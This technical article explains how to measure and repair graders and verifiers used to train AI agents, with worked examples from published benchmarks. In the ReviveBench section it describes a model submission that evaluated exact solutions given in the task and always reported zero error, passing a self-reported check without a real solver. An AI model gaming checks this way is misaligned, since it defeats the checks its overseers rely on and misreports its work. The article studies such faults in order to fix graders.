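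| 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 40% |
| 1.0, 0.2, 0.15, 0.1, 0.05, 0 | 0.25 | 0.175 | −10% |

All three rows have the same order, scores and accuracy. In the last row, only R1 does the job properly, and choosing by score is worse than choosing at random.

Reviewers who compare pairs don't produce quality figures. One substitute is the share of the other rollouts that each rollout beats, counting a tie as half a win. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) uses this conversion to turn a judge's ranking into rewards. If A comes first, B and C tie, and D comes last, they get 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. For R1 to R6, the conversion gives the equal steps in the middle row, but it gives equal steps for any strict order, so it can't be used to distinguish the three rows. To get a meaningful recovery figure, the developer needs reviewers to say, at least roughly, how much better the better rollout is.

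Some papers instead report regret, the quality lost by not choosing the best rollout. Recovery is one minus the ratio of the grader's regret to the regret of random choice. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used regret to test models that score recordings of robots. Some models had similar average error against human progress labels but differed in how often rewording the instruction changed their verdict on the same recording from failure to success. The models with more of these reversals chose worse recordings, so a low average error doesn't guarantee good choices either.

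Recovery and top-1 accuracy both ignore how the grader orders the rollouts below its top pick. A grader that puts R1 first and then reverses the rest, with R6 second and R2 last, gets 100% on both measures. But it inverts 10 of the 15 pairs, and GRPO would penalize R2, the second-best rollout, the most. The two measures are enough for someone who only wants to pick one answer, but a developer who plans to train on the scores also needs a measure of the whole order.

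### A judge with a decent correlation and poor choices

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) is the best demonstration that these measures can disagree on real data. It uses 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers: two from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, one from the same model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 was the judge and scored each answer separately on a scale of 0 to 100, at temperature zero. The dataset included a reference score for every answer, which Landesberg treated as the truth. The judge's scores were used to pick the best of the four answers.

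| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation over all answers | 0.47 | |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Pairs that the judge tied | 66.5% | |
| Accuracy on untied pairs | 67.6% | 66.3% to 68.9% |
| Tie-aware accuracy | 55.2% | |
| Average tau-b within prompts | 0.26 | 0.24 to 0.28 |
| Top-1 accuracy (chance is 25%) | 31.6% | 30.9% to 32.3% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 18.9% to 23.3% |

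A judge with a correlation of about 0.5 captured only a fifth of the possible gain over choosing at random. Landesberg points out that many teams would accept a judge with that correlation.

The explanation lies in where the correlation comes from. Landesberg splits each score into the average for its prompt and the answer's deviation from that average, and splits the reference scores in the same way. Differences between prompt averages make up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. When every prompt has the same number of answers, the overall correlation is a weighted sum of two parts:

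overall r = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r between prompts + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r within prompts

The weights on the between-prompt and within-prompt correlations are about 0.77 and 0.22. The within-prompt correlation, which measures how well the judge tells apart answers to the same prompt, is 0.27, so it contributes 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.06 to the overall correlation of 0.47. The other 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts had better answers on average. A judge that ranked answers at random within every prompt could still reach 0.41, and a perfect within-prompt correlation would raise the overall figure only to about 0.63. GRPO subtracts each group's mean score, which removes the differences between prompts that account for most of the correlation.

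Rescaling the scores doesn't help. Landesberg calibrated five judges with functions that change scores without changing their order. The overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery didn't improve, because a judge that scores the wrong answer higher still does so after rescaling.

Easy comparisons inflate the figures further. The dataset also had a deliberately bad answer for each prompt. Including these answers raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at choosing among the four serious answers. A developer who mixes constructed failures into the main sample would inflate their figures in the same way.

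### Comparing answers directly

GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and in 99% of prompts at least two answers shared the top score. Landesberg showed the judge 7,000 pairs of answers and asked which was better, to test whether it couldn't tell the answers apart or could but its scores didn't show the difference.

| | Scored separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Tie rate | 59.8% | 3.9% |
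| Accuracy on untied pairs | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Tie-aware accuracy | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery (best of two) | 21.1% | 61.2% |

On 3,662 pairs the separate scores had tied although the reference scores differed. In a direct comparison the judge chose a side in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%. So it could see many of the differences that its scores had hidden. (The 7,000 pairs include 500 with a deliberately bad answer, so the levels in the table are too high for hard choices, but both methods faced the same pairs.)

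Comparing rollouts may not always be the best way for a language-model grader to judge them. In a stricter test from the same study, judges compared all six pairs among four answers, and the answer with the best record won. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. These results are tentative because the test used only 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5. A developer who wants to grade by comparison should run the ranking test on complete groups of the size that training will use.

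The coarse scale seems to explain only part of the ties, though Landesberg mainly blames it. In the study's simulation, rounding a continuous score to 20 levels reduced recovery from 57.6% to 54.9%, and only a five-level scale reduced it a lot, to 40.8%. Twenty levels would be enough if the judge spread similar answers across them. Asking for scores out of 1,000 probably won't change much if the judge still gives every decent answer the same score.

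### How far Landesberg's result carries over

These results all concern chat answers, which a judge can read in one go. The study kept the judge fixed, trained no model on its scores, and describes its remarks about training as an analogy. The four answers also came from different models or instructions, whereas a GRPO group comes from one model. A pilot that drew four answers from a single model found an overall correlation of 0.70, a correlation within prompts of 0.29 and recovery of 2.2%, but these figures are unreliable because the pilot had only 24 prompts and used another language model as the reference.

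The overall correlation seems to exceed the within-prompt correlation consistently, but the size of the gap is less certain. In a comparison on 500 prompts, the overall correlation was higher for all five judges, from Llama-3.3-70B (0.31 against 0.23, with 18.6% recovery) to GPT-5.2 (0.87 against 0.70, with 69.4%). It was also higher on 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, where correctness is objective, though the gap was smaller (0.38 against 0.30). Only 30% of the variance in correctness there was between problems, so agreement about difficulty could contribute less to the overall correlation. Agent tasks could fall anywhere in this range. If a training set runs from trivial to nearly impossible tasks, much of the variance will be between tasks, and the overall correlation will be a correspondingly weaker measure of whether the grader ranks rollouts correctly within each task.

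### How many pairs, from how many tasks

The usual formulas for a margin of error assume that pairs are independent, but pairs from the same group aren't. In the six-rollout example, one misjudged rollout causes both inversions.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much clustering can matter for ordinary benchmarks. One reading test has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller treated the questions as independent, the standard error of a model's score was 0.44 points. Allowing for the shared passages roughly tripled it, to 1.34. He recommends reporting the number of clusters (passages in this test, tasks in a test of a grader) beside the number of questions. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the need for this correction depends on how the data were collected. A developer who samples tasks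 and then samples rollouts within them should cluster the standard errors by task.

The simplest way to do that is a bootstrap over whole tasks, which Landesberg also used, with prompts as the unit:

1. From the tasks in the test, draw the same number again at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the judged pairs of every task drawn.
3. Recalculate the measure.
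4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

A rough formula is enough for planning. If each task supplies m pairs, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two pairs from the same task, then n pairs give about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent pairs. The table assumes 300 verdicts, an inversion rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.3. The correlation is a guess, which a pilot can replace with an estimate.

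| How the 300 pairs are spread | Worth in independent pairs | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, 1 pair each | 300 | ±3.4 points |
| 100 tasks, 3 pairs each | 188 | ±4.3 points |
| 20 tasks, 15 pairs each | 58 | ±7.7 points |

It is usually better to sample a few pairs from each of many tasks than to take many pairs from a few tasks. Sampling only one pair per task isn't always the best use of reviewers' hours, because they need time to understand each new task. Tau-b also requires complete groups.

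If reviewers find no inversions in 60 independent pairs, the true inversion rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of pairs, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 pairs with no inversions. If the 60 pairs are all the pairs from four groups of six rollouts, they cover only four tasks. For a fault that affects either a whole task or none of it, the upper limit on the share of faulty tasks is then 53%. Bootstrapping can't measure this uncertainty, because every resample of a sample with no inversions also has none, which gives an interval from zero to zero.

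A new grader and an old one should be compared on the same pairs. Suppose the old grader gets 20 of 100 independent pairs wrong and the new one gets 12 wrong. If the graders scored separate samples, the margin of error on the eight-point difference would be about ±10 points, so the improvement could be luck. If they scored the same 100 pairs, and the new grader corrected ten of the old one's errors but got two other pairs wrong that the old one had right, the margin would be about ±6.6 points, and the eight-point difference would be enough to show an improvement. Miller recommends paired comparisons between models for the same reason.

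### Breaking the result down

An average over all pairs can hide the fault the test is meant to find. In this made-up example, the grader never gives both rollouts in a pair the same score, and the reviewers have grouped the pairs by how the better rollout solved the task.

| The better rollout's solution | Pairs | Inversions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected path | 270 | 8 | 97% |
| Another path | 30 | 18 | 40% |
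| All | 300 | 26 | 91% |

The grader ranked the worse rollout higher in 18 of the 30 pairs (60%) where the better one took an alternative path, compared with 3% of pairs where the better one took the expected path. This difference isn't visible in the overall accuracy of 91%, which a grader with randomly distributed errors could also produce. If the 30 pairs come from different tasks, the 95% interval for the 60% rate runs from 42% to 75%. Thirty pairs are therefore too few to show that the grader inverts more than half of such pairs, but they are enough to show that it does far worse on them than on the expected path.

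Reporting two averages is a simple safeguard. *ToolRM* (2025) tests graders of tool calls on 2,983 examples in nine groups, covering 20 types of error, and reports both the average weighted by group size and the plain average over groups. For the table above, these would be 91% and 69%, a gap wide enough to justify checking the rows.

Solution type is the most important split for finding a single-path grader, but somebody has to read the rollouts to label it. Other splits can be computed from the logs. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark of paired agent trajectories, records total tokens, the share that came from tools and the number of turns, so researchers can break down graders' results by each. If a grader does well when the better rollout is longer and badly when it's shorter, it is probably rewarding length.

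Splitting the pairs by score gap helps distinguish noise from a systematic fault. A noisy grader mostly inverts pairs with similar scores. In the six-rollout example, the five pairs with a gap of 0.2 or 0.4 are all in the correct order, and both inversions are among the four pairs with a gap of 0.6. Errors at large gaps mean the grader is badly misjudging something, and they deserve attention before errors at small gaps, however many of those there are.

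Splitting the pairs more ways leaves fewer in each cell. With 20 cells, an average of one 95% interval will miss the true value by chance. It's sensible to choose two or three splits before looking at the results, and to treat any pattern noticed later as a reason to judge more pairs of that kind.

### Why there is no universal pass mark

Landesberg's thresholds for picking the best of four chat answers won't transfer to agents, so they can't be used to decide whether a grader is safe to train on. They shift too much even between samples of chat answers. Landesberg estimates that recovering half of the possible gain takes a tie-aware accuracy of about 60% and a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42, and that recovering a quarter takes 54% and 0.17. The study's main judge exceeded both marks for a quarter, with 55.2% and 0.27, but recovered only 21.0%. The same judge recovered 79.8% in the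 40-prompt pilot when it scored answers separately, a difference that Landesberg doesn't explain.

Accuracy also predicts training results only loosely. *R-Align* (2026) trained models with various language-model judges and found correlations of 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 between the training results and the judges' accuracy on three sets of human preferences. On one of the sets, accuracy varied only between about 73% and 76%, which leaves little room for a strong correlation. But a stricter score that also took the judges' reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95 on that set, so the trained models did differ in ways that accuracy missed. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its accuracy figures predicted best-of-N selection well, but that results after training also depended on whether the grader and the trained model came from the same model family.

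One reason is that inversions do different amounts of harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves in a simplified setting that a wrong score usually does little damage if it is below the model's current average, or if the model hardly ever produces that output. The first condition doesn't apply to the best output, which is R1 in the example. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even speed up learning, because it keeps the model from getting stuck producing it. The paper also introduces versions of ranking accuracy that weight errors by their expected harm. These usually predicted results after training better than plain accuracy did, but sometimes still only weakly.

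Recovery is also an imperfect guide to training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) degraded a verifier for school mathematics and used it both to train a small model and to select among 16,384 finished answers to 512 questions. Degrading the verifier hurt training much less than selection. The paper argues that this is because GRPO's normalisation cancels any change that only shifts or stretches the scores. Low recovery may therefore overstate how much evenly spread noise harms training. The same argument doesn't cover errors concentrated on one kind of solution, because they change the order of the scores and not just the scale.

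Because of how GRPO works, the better rollout must on average score higher than the worse one within every important type of solution, or more training will make matters worse. Beyond that, the developer has to set limits on ties and inversions for each case, preferably before seeing any results. A team training a refund agent might tolerate many ties and some inversions over tone, but no inversion in which a rollout that skipped the identity check scored higher. The upper end of the confidence interval for each rate, not just the estimate, should fall within the team's limit.

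## Tracing an inversion to its cause and repairing the grader

An inversion may come from a fault in the grader, the task, the environment or the reference verdict. Each needs a different repair, and changing a grader that was right makes it worse. It therefore helps to trace some inversions by hand before changing anything, starting with those that have the largest score gap.

### Five steps for a flagged pair

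1. Confirm the verdict. Give the pair to a second reviewer, still without the scores, and have both reviewers point to their evidence in the files or the transcript.
2. Run the grader again on the same two stored rollouts, perhaps five times. If the order changes between runs, the grader is noisy on this pair.
3. Check the environment. Look for timeouts, failed model calls, missing files and unavailable services, both in the rollouts and in the grading run.
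4. Find the check that separated the two rollouts. List the result of every test or criterion for both, and look at the ones that differ.
5. Ask whether the task states that requirement, or whether the agent could have learned it from the material it had.

In the six-rollout example, R1 was the best rollout but scored 0.4, while R2 and R3 scored 1.0. Suppose the score is the share of five checks that a rollout passes, so R1 failed three checks that R2 passed. Suppose also that all three checks open a results file in one particular folder, and R1 saved its file in a different one. The task never names a folder, so R1's low score is a false negative. The checks also overlap, so saving the file in a different folder made R1 fail three checks instead of one.

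In a confirmed inversion, a pass/fail grader has passed the worse rollout and failed the better one, so at least one mark is wrong. If the worse rollout is acceptable, the better one must be too, and its fail is a false negative. If the worse rollout is unacceptable, its pass is a false positive, and the better rollout's fail may be right or wrong.

| Cause | What the steps turn up | First repair |
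|---|---|---|
| False negative | The separating check enforces something nobody needs | Rewrite the check around the real requirement |
| False positive | The worse rollout got its marks without meeting a real requirement | Add or tighten a check |
| Ambiguous task | Two reasonable readings lead to opposite orders | Reword the task |
| Faulty environment | One rollout failed for reasons outside the agent's control | Fix the environment and collect new rollouts |
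| Mistaken reviewer | The second reviewer finds evidence that the first one missed | Correct the verdict and leave the grader alone |

A faulty environment can look like a weak model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose first runs ended without producing any code. Its longest turns took up to half an hour, but the software running the agent timed out requests after about six minutes without data.

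Reviewers often make mistakes too. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had outside annotators judge 106 web-agent rollouts, first on their own and then with a grader's verdict and reasoning. The annotators changed 34 of their verdicts on whether the agent had succeeded (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator had accepted a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche because the agent had set the right filters, then noticed a cheaper listing in the filtered results.

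That mistake was worth correcting, but some of the 31 changes may reflect deference to the grader's argument. It is safer to show the second reviewer the relevant screenshot or file without the grader's verdict. Reviewers should also recheck a random sample of the pairs on which they agreed with the grader, because if they recheck only the inversions, every correction they make will be in the grader's favour.

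### Warning signs that need no labels

Reviewing pairs is slow. Scores that a developer already has can help decide which tasks to look at first.

A task that nobody passes may be very hard, or its grader may reject everything. Running the reference solution through the grader doesn't always show which is true, because the reference and the grading formula can share a wrong assumption. Liu and colleagues use what they call an achievability probe, in which they solve every case by the method the task description prescribes and record the remaining error. On the first run, they found four tolerances that the prescribed methods didn't meet. They deleted one case because they couldn't show that anyone could reach its threshold.

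Another sign is that stronger models do worse than weaker ones, as happened on the METR tasks that penalised agents for stopping at the stated threshold. Test designers measure this with item discrimination. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines it as the correlation, across models, between the score on one item and the total score on all the others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, one question had a discrimination of 0.84, so models that did well on the other questions usually got it right. Two other questions had values that were near zero or negative, which suggests that they are faulty.

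*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a model from educational testing in which

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. If a is 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a model one unit below it succeeds 27% of the time. If a is −1, the two figures swap. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) points out that some widely used measures of item quality capture the strength of a relationship but not its direction. Those measures would not detect the swap.

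Estimating a task's discrimination reliably takes many models. The MMLU-Pro part of the data-release study used 72. With five models, a sound task whose true correlation is 0.5 would show a negative correlation about one time in six, assuming normally distributed scores. A developer with five models should therefore read a task that has a negative value rather than delete it on that basis alone.

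A third sign is that many rollouts agree on the same "wrong" answer. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the reference, which had applied a scale factor that the task description never defined. By contrast, when three related models failed at building a circuit simulator, they failed on different sets of circuits, with only two in common. Those two are the obvious ones to check for a grading fault.

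Agreement among candidates can mislead, however. In one case four candidates agreed on an area that differed from the reference, and the reference was right. The program that generated the test data had repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring it, and the grading program had not, so the two programs defined area differently. Models can also share a mistake. This is a particular worry within a training group, because all the rollouts come from one model. Agreement between different model families is therefore better evidence.

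These signs are unlikely to reveal a typical single-path grader. If nine rollouts in ten take the expected path, the task has a healthy pass rate, strong models pass it more often than weak ones, and the rejected alternative is too rare to form a consensus. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items* looks only for items that are bad overall, not those that work badly for one group. A grader that wrongly fails one kind of solution has this group-specific fault, and finding it still requires pairs and reviewers.

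### The software-revival audit

The currency and polygon cases come from ReviveBench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues. In ten of its tasks, an agent must get old scientific software running again, and in thirteen it must write an engineering or business program from a public specification. Hidden programs grade the results. While building and auditing the benchmark, the researchers logged 28 defects in its graders. Of these, 24 made the graders reject correct work and two made them accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers first blamed the model.

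The ratio of 24 to 2 probably overstates how much more common false negatives are, because people look for the reason when a strong model fails but rarely investigate a pass. The figures also count defects, not rollouts, so they aren't error rates. Still, they show that a grader made entirely of executable checks, with no language model, can be wrong in many places.

Both false positives came from rules that looked reasonable. Three criteria gave full marks for passing at least 90% of the cases. One of them had 13 circuit designs, so passing 12 was enough, and a circuit passed even though the grader had proof that it was wrong. A percentage threshold makes sense when small numerical differences are harmless, but not when a single failure proves an error.

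The other one concerned computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which simulates flows by dividing space into a grid and solving equations on it. The task description included exact solutions for its test cases, and one submission was a 134-line program that evaluated those formulas without using a grid. It always reported zero for the flow's divergence, a measure of numerical error that the grader required. It missed full marks only because one output field had the wrong name. The researchers changed only that name in a copy of the program, and the copy passed every check.

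The grader had relied on a number that the program reported about itself. The researchers had avoided this in a separate circuit-layout task by recomputing the wire length from the submitted layout. They withdrew an earlier claim that passing the CFD task showed real solver ability, although the three strongest models had written real solvers of 477 to 1,560 lines.

A reference program can also contain errors that calibration never reveals. If the program supplies the expected answers, testing the grader on it only compares the program with itself. One such error, in the timing of an industrial controller, went unnoticed until three models produced identical logs that ran one step ahead of the reference. The worked example in the task description agreed with the models. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping at least one test whose answer someone has worked out by hand.

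### Repairs and their risks

| Repair | Fault it addresses | Error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| Check the final state instead of the steps | Required tool calls that nobody needs | Passes a refund made without the identity check |
| Accept equivalent answers and small differences | An answer key that is too exact | Passes a wrong answer that happens to be close |
| Add more reference solutions | Only one valid result accepted | Still fails the next valid solution nobody listed |
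| State the hidden requirement in the task | A real requirement the agent couldn't know | Gives away part of the solution |
| Remove invented or overlapping criteria | Marks lost for things nobody asked for, or lost twice | Drops something the user did want |
| Let the grader open the files | Verdicts based on the agent's own account | A grader with write access can alter the work |

ReviveBench gives an example of how a tolerance can let a wrong answer pass. A model wrote a solid-modelling program in which one surface faced the wrong way, and the program returned a volume of −598.60 where the reference was 598.997. A check that compared only magnitudes would pass this answer, because they differ by less than 0.1%. Tolerance rules should specify what may vary, such as rounding or units, and require everything else to match exactly.

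Extra references help when the valid solutions are few and known. In the flight case, for example, the verifier could accept either an unchanged booking or an upgraded one with the new flights. When solutions are open-ended, it is better to test a property they all share. For a bug fix, that means running the program and checking its behaviour, without importing any function by name.

Stating a hidden requirement changes the task. Neither the agents that produced the old rollouts nor the reviewers had seen the new sentence, so the developer needs new rollouts and new verdicts. The other repairs in the table usually leave the task unchanged, so the developer can test them on rollouts already collected.

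### Removing invented and overlapping criteria

Rubrics written by a language model often contain requirements that nobody set, which Rosset and colleagues call phantom criteria. They found this problem while developing the Universal Verifier, which writes a rubric for each web task and scores the rollout against it using the agent's actions and screenshots. In one task, a user wanted a music event from Eventbrite and songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also asked for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent failed with 5 of 9 points under that rubric, but passed with 5 of 6 without those three criteria.

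The new rubrics sometimes changed more than that. In a hotel task, the old rubric gave no points for finding the cheapest suitable hotel, and the new one gave full points for it. The examples are all rollouts that deserved to pass, so they can't show whether the new rubrics also pass rollouts that should fail.

Overlapping criteria deduct points several times for one mistake. A user asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname, and the agent picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The improved rubric deducts points for the wrong name but not again for looking up the wrong man's net worth. This grades the agent's steps more fairly, but the user still gets a wrong answer, so the Universal Verifier separately judges whether the user got what they asked for. A developer who trained only on the new rubrics' points would lose that check.

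When one model call both wrote the rubric and scored the rollout, it tended to write criteria that the rollout already met, so the verifier now writes the rubric before it sees the rollout. It also marks some criteria as conditional. If a user asks for the price of a window seat on a direct flight and there is no direct flight, the price criterion is left out of the total.

Rosset and colleagues informally estimate that better rubrics account for about half of the gain in agreement with people. *C2* (2026), a study of reward models that use rubrics, found that poor rubrics mislead the grader. Training the grader to judge whether a rubric is helpful before following it improved accuracy by up to 6.5 points on one test of reward models.

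### What the Universal Verifier gained

Rosset and colleagues compared their verifier with two older graders, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on 140 rollouts labelled in-house and on the 106 labelled by the outside annotators. The table shows agreement on whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

| Grader | Kappa, in-house | False negatives | False positives | Kappa, outside | False negatives | False positives |
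|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 24% | 45% | 0.13 | 12% | 60% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 44% | 10% | 0.36 | 18% | 28% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 33% | 22% | 0.26 | 12% | 40% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 57% | 7% | 0.31 | 29% | 26% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 32% | 1% | 0.58 | 31% | 8% |

The new verifier agrees with people much better, almost entirely because it accepts less bad work. It still rejects nearly a third of the successful rollouts, and on the outside set it rejects more of them than the original versions of the older graders did. The study doesn't report which successes it rejects, but if they are mostly unusual solutions, training on its verdicts would discourage such solutions, as the airline verifier does.

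Giving the older graders a stronger model didn't solve the problem either, and mainly made them stricter. With GPT-5.2, WebVoyager's false positive rate on the in-house set fell from 45% to 10%, but its false negative rate rose from 24% to 44%.

The outside figures also favor the new verifier because they use the final labels, which annotators gave after reading its reasoning. Against the labels the annotators first gave independently, its kappa was 0.39 and it rejected 62% of the successes. Two annotators working independently had a kappa of 0.57 with each other. So the claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other holds only for the final labels. Some of the difference between the two sets of labels reflects real oversights like the Porsche, but the study doesn't show how much.

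### Letting the grader inspect files

A grader that reads only the transcript can't check the agent's claims about what is in a spreadsheet. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares four graders that differ in what they can access. Gandalf, the paper's own grader, is an agent that works in the same environment as the graded agent. It opens the original files and chooses its own checks for each criterion. It runs only after the rollout has finished, on a temporary copy and under a separate user account, so it can't change what it grades. Archipelago gets text extracted from the changed files, Agent-as-a-Judge opens files through a fixed workflow, and AutoRubric reads only the transcript.

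Two investment bankers judged 2,464 criteria on 24 banking tasks. They agreed on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. A second, unpublished set had 396 criteria on personal tasks such as sending messages and managing a calendar. The table shows the share of criteria that each grader got wrong.

| What the grader had to do | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
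| Confirm a single stated figure | 4.8% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Recompute a derived figure | 7.0% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 11.8% |
| Check accounting conventions | 10.9% | 13.0% | 23.9% | 16.2% |
| Trace a value between sheets or files | 15.4% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| Judge layout and presentation | 16.1% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
| All banking criteria | 9.2% | 10.3% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| All personal-task criteria | 5.3% | 21.8% | 19.8% | 7.6% |

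File access helps with derived figures and accounting rules, but it isn't enough. Agent-as-a-Judge can open files but made the most errors on the banking tasks, while AutoRubric can't open them and came within two points of Gandalf. Archipelago did badly on the personal tasks, probably in part because a snapshot of files doesn't show whether the agent sent a message. The transcript does, which may be why AutoRubric did well there. The four graders differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of file access.

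Dücker and colleagues also tried Gandalf with and without two extras, the environment's own data tools and written guidance on banking conventions. Neither clearly improved its accuracy. The guidance made it stricter, so it caught more of the unmet criteria but also wrongly marked more met criteria as unmet. The data set has only one rollout per task, so it can't show whether any of these graders would rank two attempts at the same task correctly.

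### Measuring both errors again after a repair

Every repair changes which work the grader accepts, so the developer has to measure false negatives, false positives, inversions and ties again, including on the constructed cases. A repaired airline verifier should now pass the cabin upgrade but still fail the rollout that upgrades the cabin without moving the flights.

When Rosset and colleagues let a coding agent revise their finished verifier, they required it to undo any change that raised the false positive rate, however much agreement improved. Of ten changes, the agent kept four, undid four because false positives rose, and undid two because kappa fell. One of those two drops in kappa was probably due to chance, because when the agent later ran an unchanged verifier with identical prompts, kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71. The agent then tried that change again and kept it.

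Before repairing a grader, a developer can run it several times to see how much its results vary. An improvement smaller than that variation may be due to chance.

### Re-scoring stored rollouts

Comparing an old and a new grader on the same rollouts takes little compute because the agent doesn't have to run again. NVIDIA's *Reverify Rollouts* describes a command for this in the company's NeMo Gym software. The command needs two files from the original run, one with the rollouts and one with what the verifier was given for each task, such as the expected answer. It matches entries in the two files by task and rollout number, sends each rollout to the changed verifier and writes the new scores to a separate file.

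This requires a verifier whose result depends only on the stored data and the verifier's own settings. NeMo Gym calls such verifiers stateless. It labels a verifier "unsupported" if it relies on something that existed only during the original run, because the new scores could then be wrong without any error message. Every verifier is labeled "unknown" until someone checks it. The command refuses to run on unsupported or unknown verifiers unless the user overrides it, in which case it marks the output file as unsafe. A verifier that queries a live booking database would be unsupported, so a developer who expects to repair the grader should save the final database with each rollout.

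If the grader is a language model, some scores will change just because re-scoring calls the model again. Re-scoring the rollouts with the old settings as well shows how many scores change for this reason.

Liu and colleagues re-score the old runs if the repair leaves the task description unchanged, but run the agents again if it adds information to the description.

The repair for the six rollouts is to have the grader look for the results file wherever the agent saved it. R1 then passes all five checks and scores 1.0, and the other scores stay the same.

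| Measure | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 11 | 12 |
| Inversions | 2 | 0 |
| Ties | 2 | 3 |
| Tie-aware accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.64 | 12 / √(12 × 15) = 0.89 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0% | 33% |
| R1's advantage | −0.26 | +0.96 |

Training would now reinforce R1, but R2 and R3 also get +0.96. The grader no longer favours the wrong rollout, but it still can't pick out the best one. There are more ties because two inversions have turned into ties, so the increase is no reason to reject the repair.

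### Keeping unseen pairs for the final check

A developer who reads 20 inversions and adjusts the grader until they disappear may have written rules that fit only those 20. To check whether the repairs work in general, the developer should leave some pairs unread until the end. The pairs should be split by task, since pairs from the same task aren't independent. With 100 tasks, the developer might use 60 for repairs and 40 for the final check.

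Choosing between several repairs creates the same problem in a milder form. Suppose ten versions of a grader all have a true inversion rate of 10%, and the developer tests each on 100 independent pairs. The standard error is 3 points, and if the ten results vary independently, the lowest measured rate will average about 5%. Testing all ten on the same pairs reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Rosset and colleagues used their 140 in-house rollouts for this kind of tuning over 32 experiments, which is a reason to trust the kappa of 0.64 a little less.

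If the final check fails and the developer uses its pairs to repair the grader again, those pairs become repair pairs, and the next final check needs new ones.

### Breaking ties with Behavioral Self-Rewarding

Even a pass/fail grader that makes no errors leaves ties between good and mediocre rollouts. Behavioral Self-Rewarding, a method by Wu and colleagues, can break these ties during training by adding small bonuses and deductions to a verifier's scores. The model being trained acts as the judge, so it doesn't require training a second model.

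1. The verifier scores eight rollouts of a software task, and the method sorts them into passes and fails.
2. It shortens each transcript by removing the model's reasoning and cutting long outputs, and keeps the agent's actions exactly.
3. The model compares two rollouts with the same result, picks the better one and calls the preference slight, clear or strong. It compares fails by their progress towards the bug, and passes by how efficient and well-aimed the fix was. Eight rollouts with one result need 20 comparisons instead of all 28.
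4. A Bradley–Terry model, which turns the results of pairwise contests into a rating for each contestant, gives every rollout a rating.
5. The method sets small differences from the average rating to zero and turns the rest into bonuses and deductions that cancel out.

Limiting the size of the adjustments keeps every pass above every fail. If a₀ is the largest adjustment for a fail and a₁ the largest for a pass, a fail scores at most a₀ and a pass at least 1 − a₁, so the adjustments must satisfy a₀ + a₁ < 1.

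The rankings themselves seem to matter. With a 14-billion-parameter model and the shorter of two training runs, the method raised accuracy on SWE-bench Verified from 31.0% to 33.2%, while random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9%. A 32-billion-parameter model gained less, from 34.4% to 35.5%. These figures average three evaluations of each trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. In the 14-billion-parameter setting, the comparisons added about 20% to the training time. The judge's choices only partly matched those of a larger outside model, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.6 to 0.7, and the match weakened late in training.

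The method helped least with ties between passes. Ranking only the passes raised average accuracy to 32.0%, but lowered the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in three tries from 45.0% to 44.0%. Ranking only the fails raised that share to 46.6%. The evidence for using the method on a tie at the top, like the one between R1, R2 and R3, is therefore weak.

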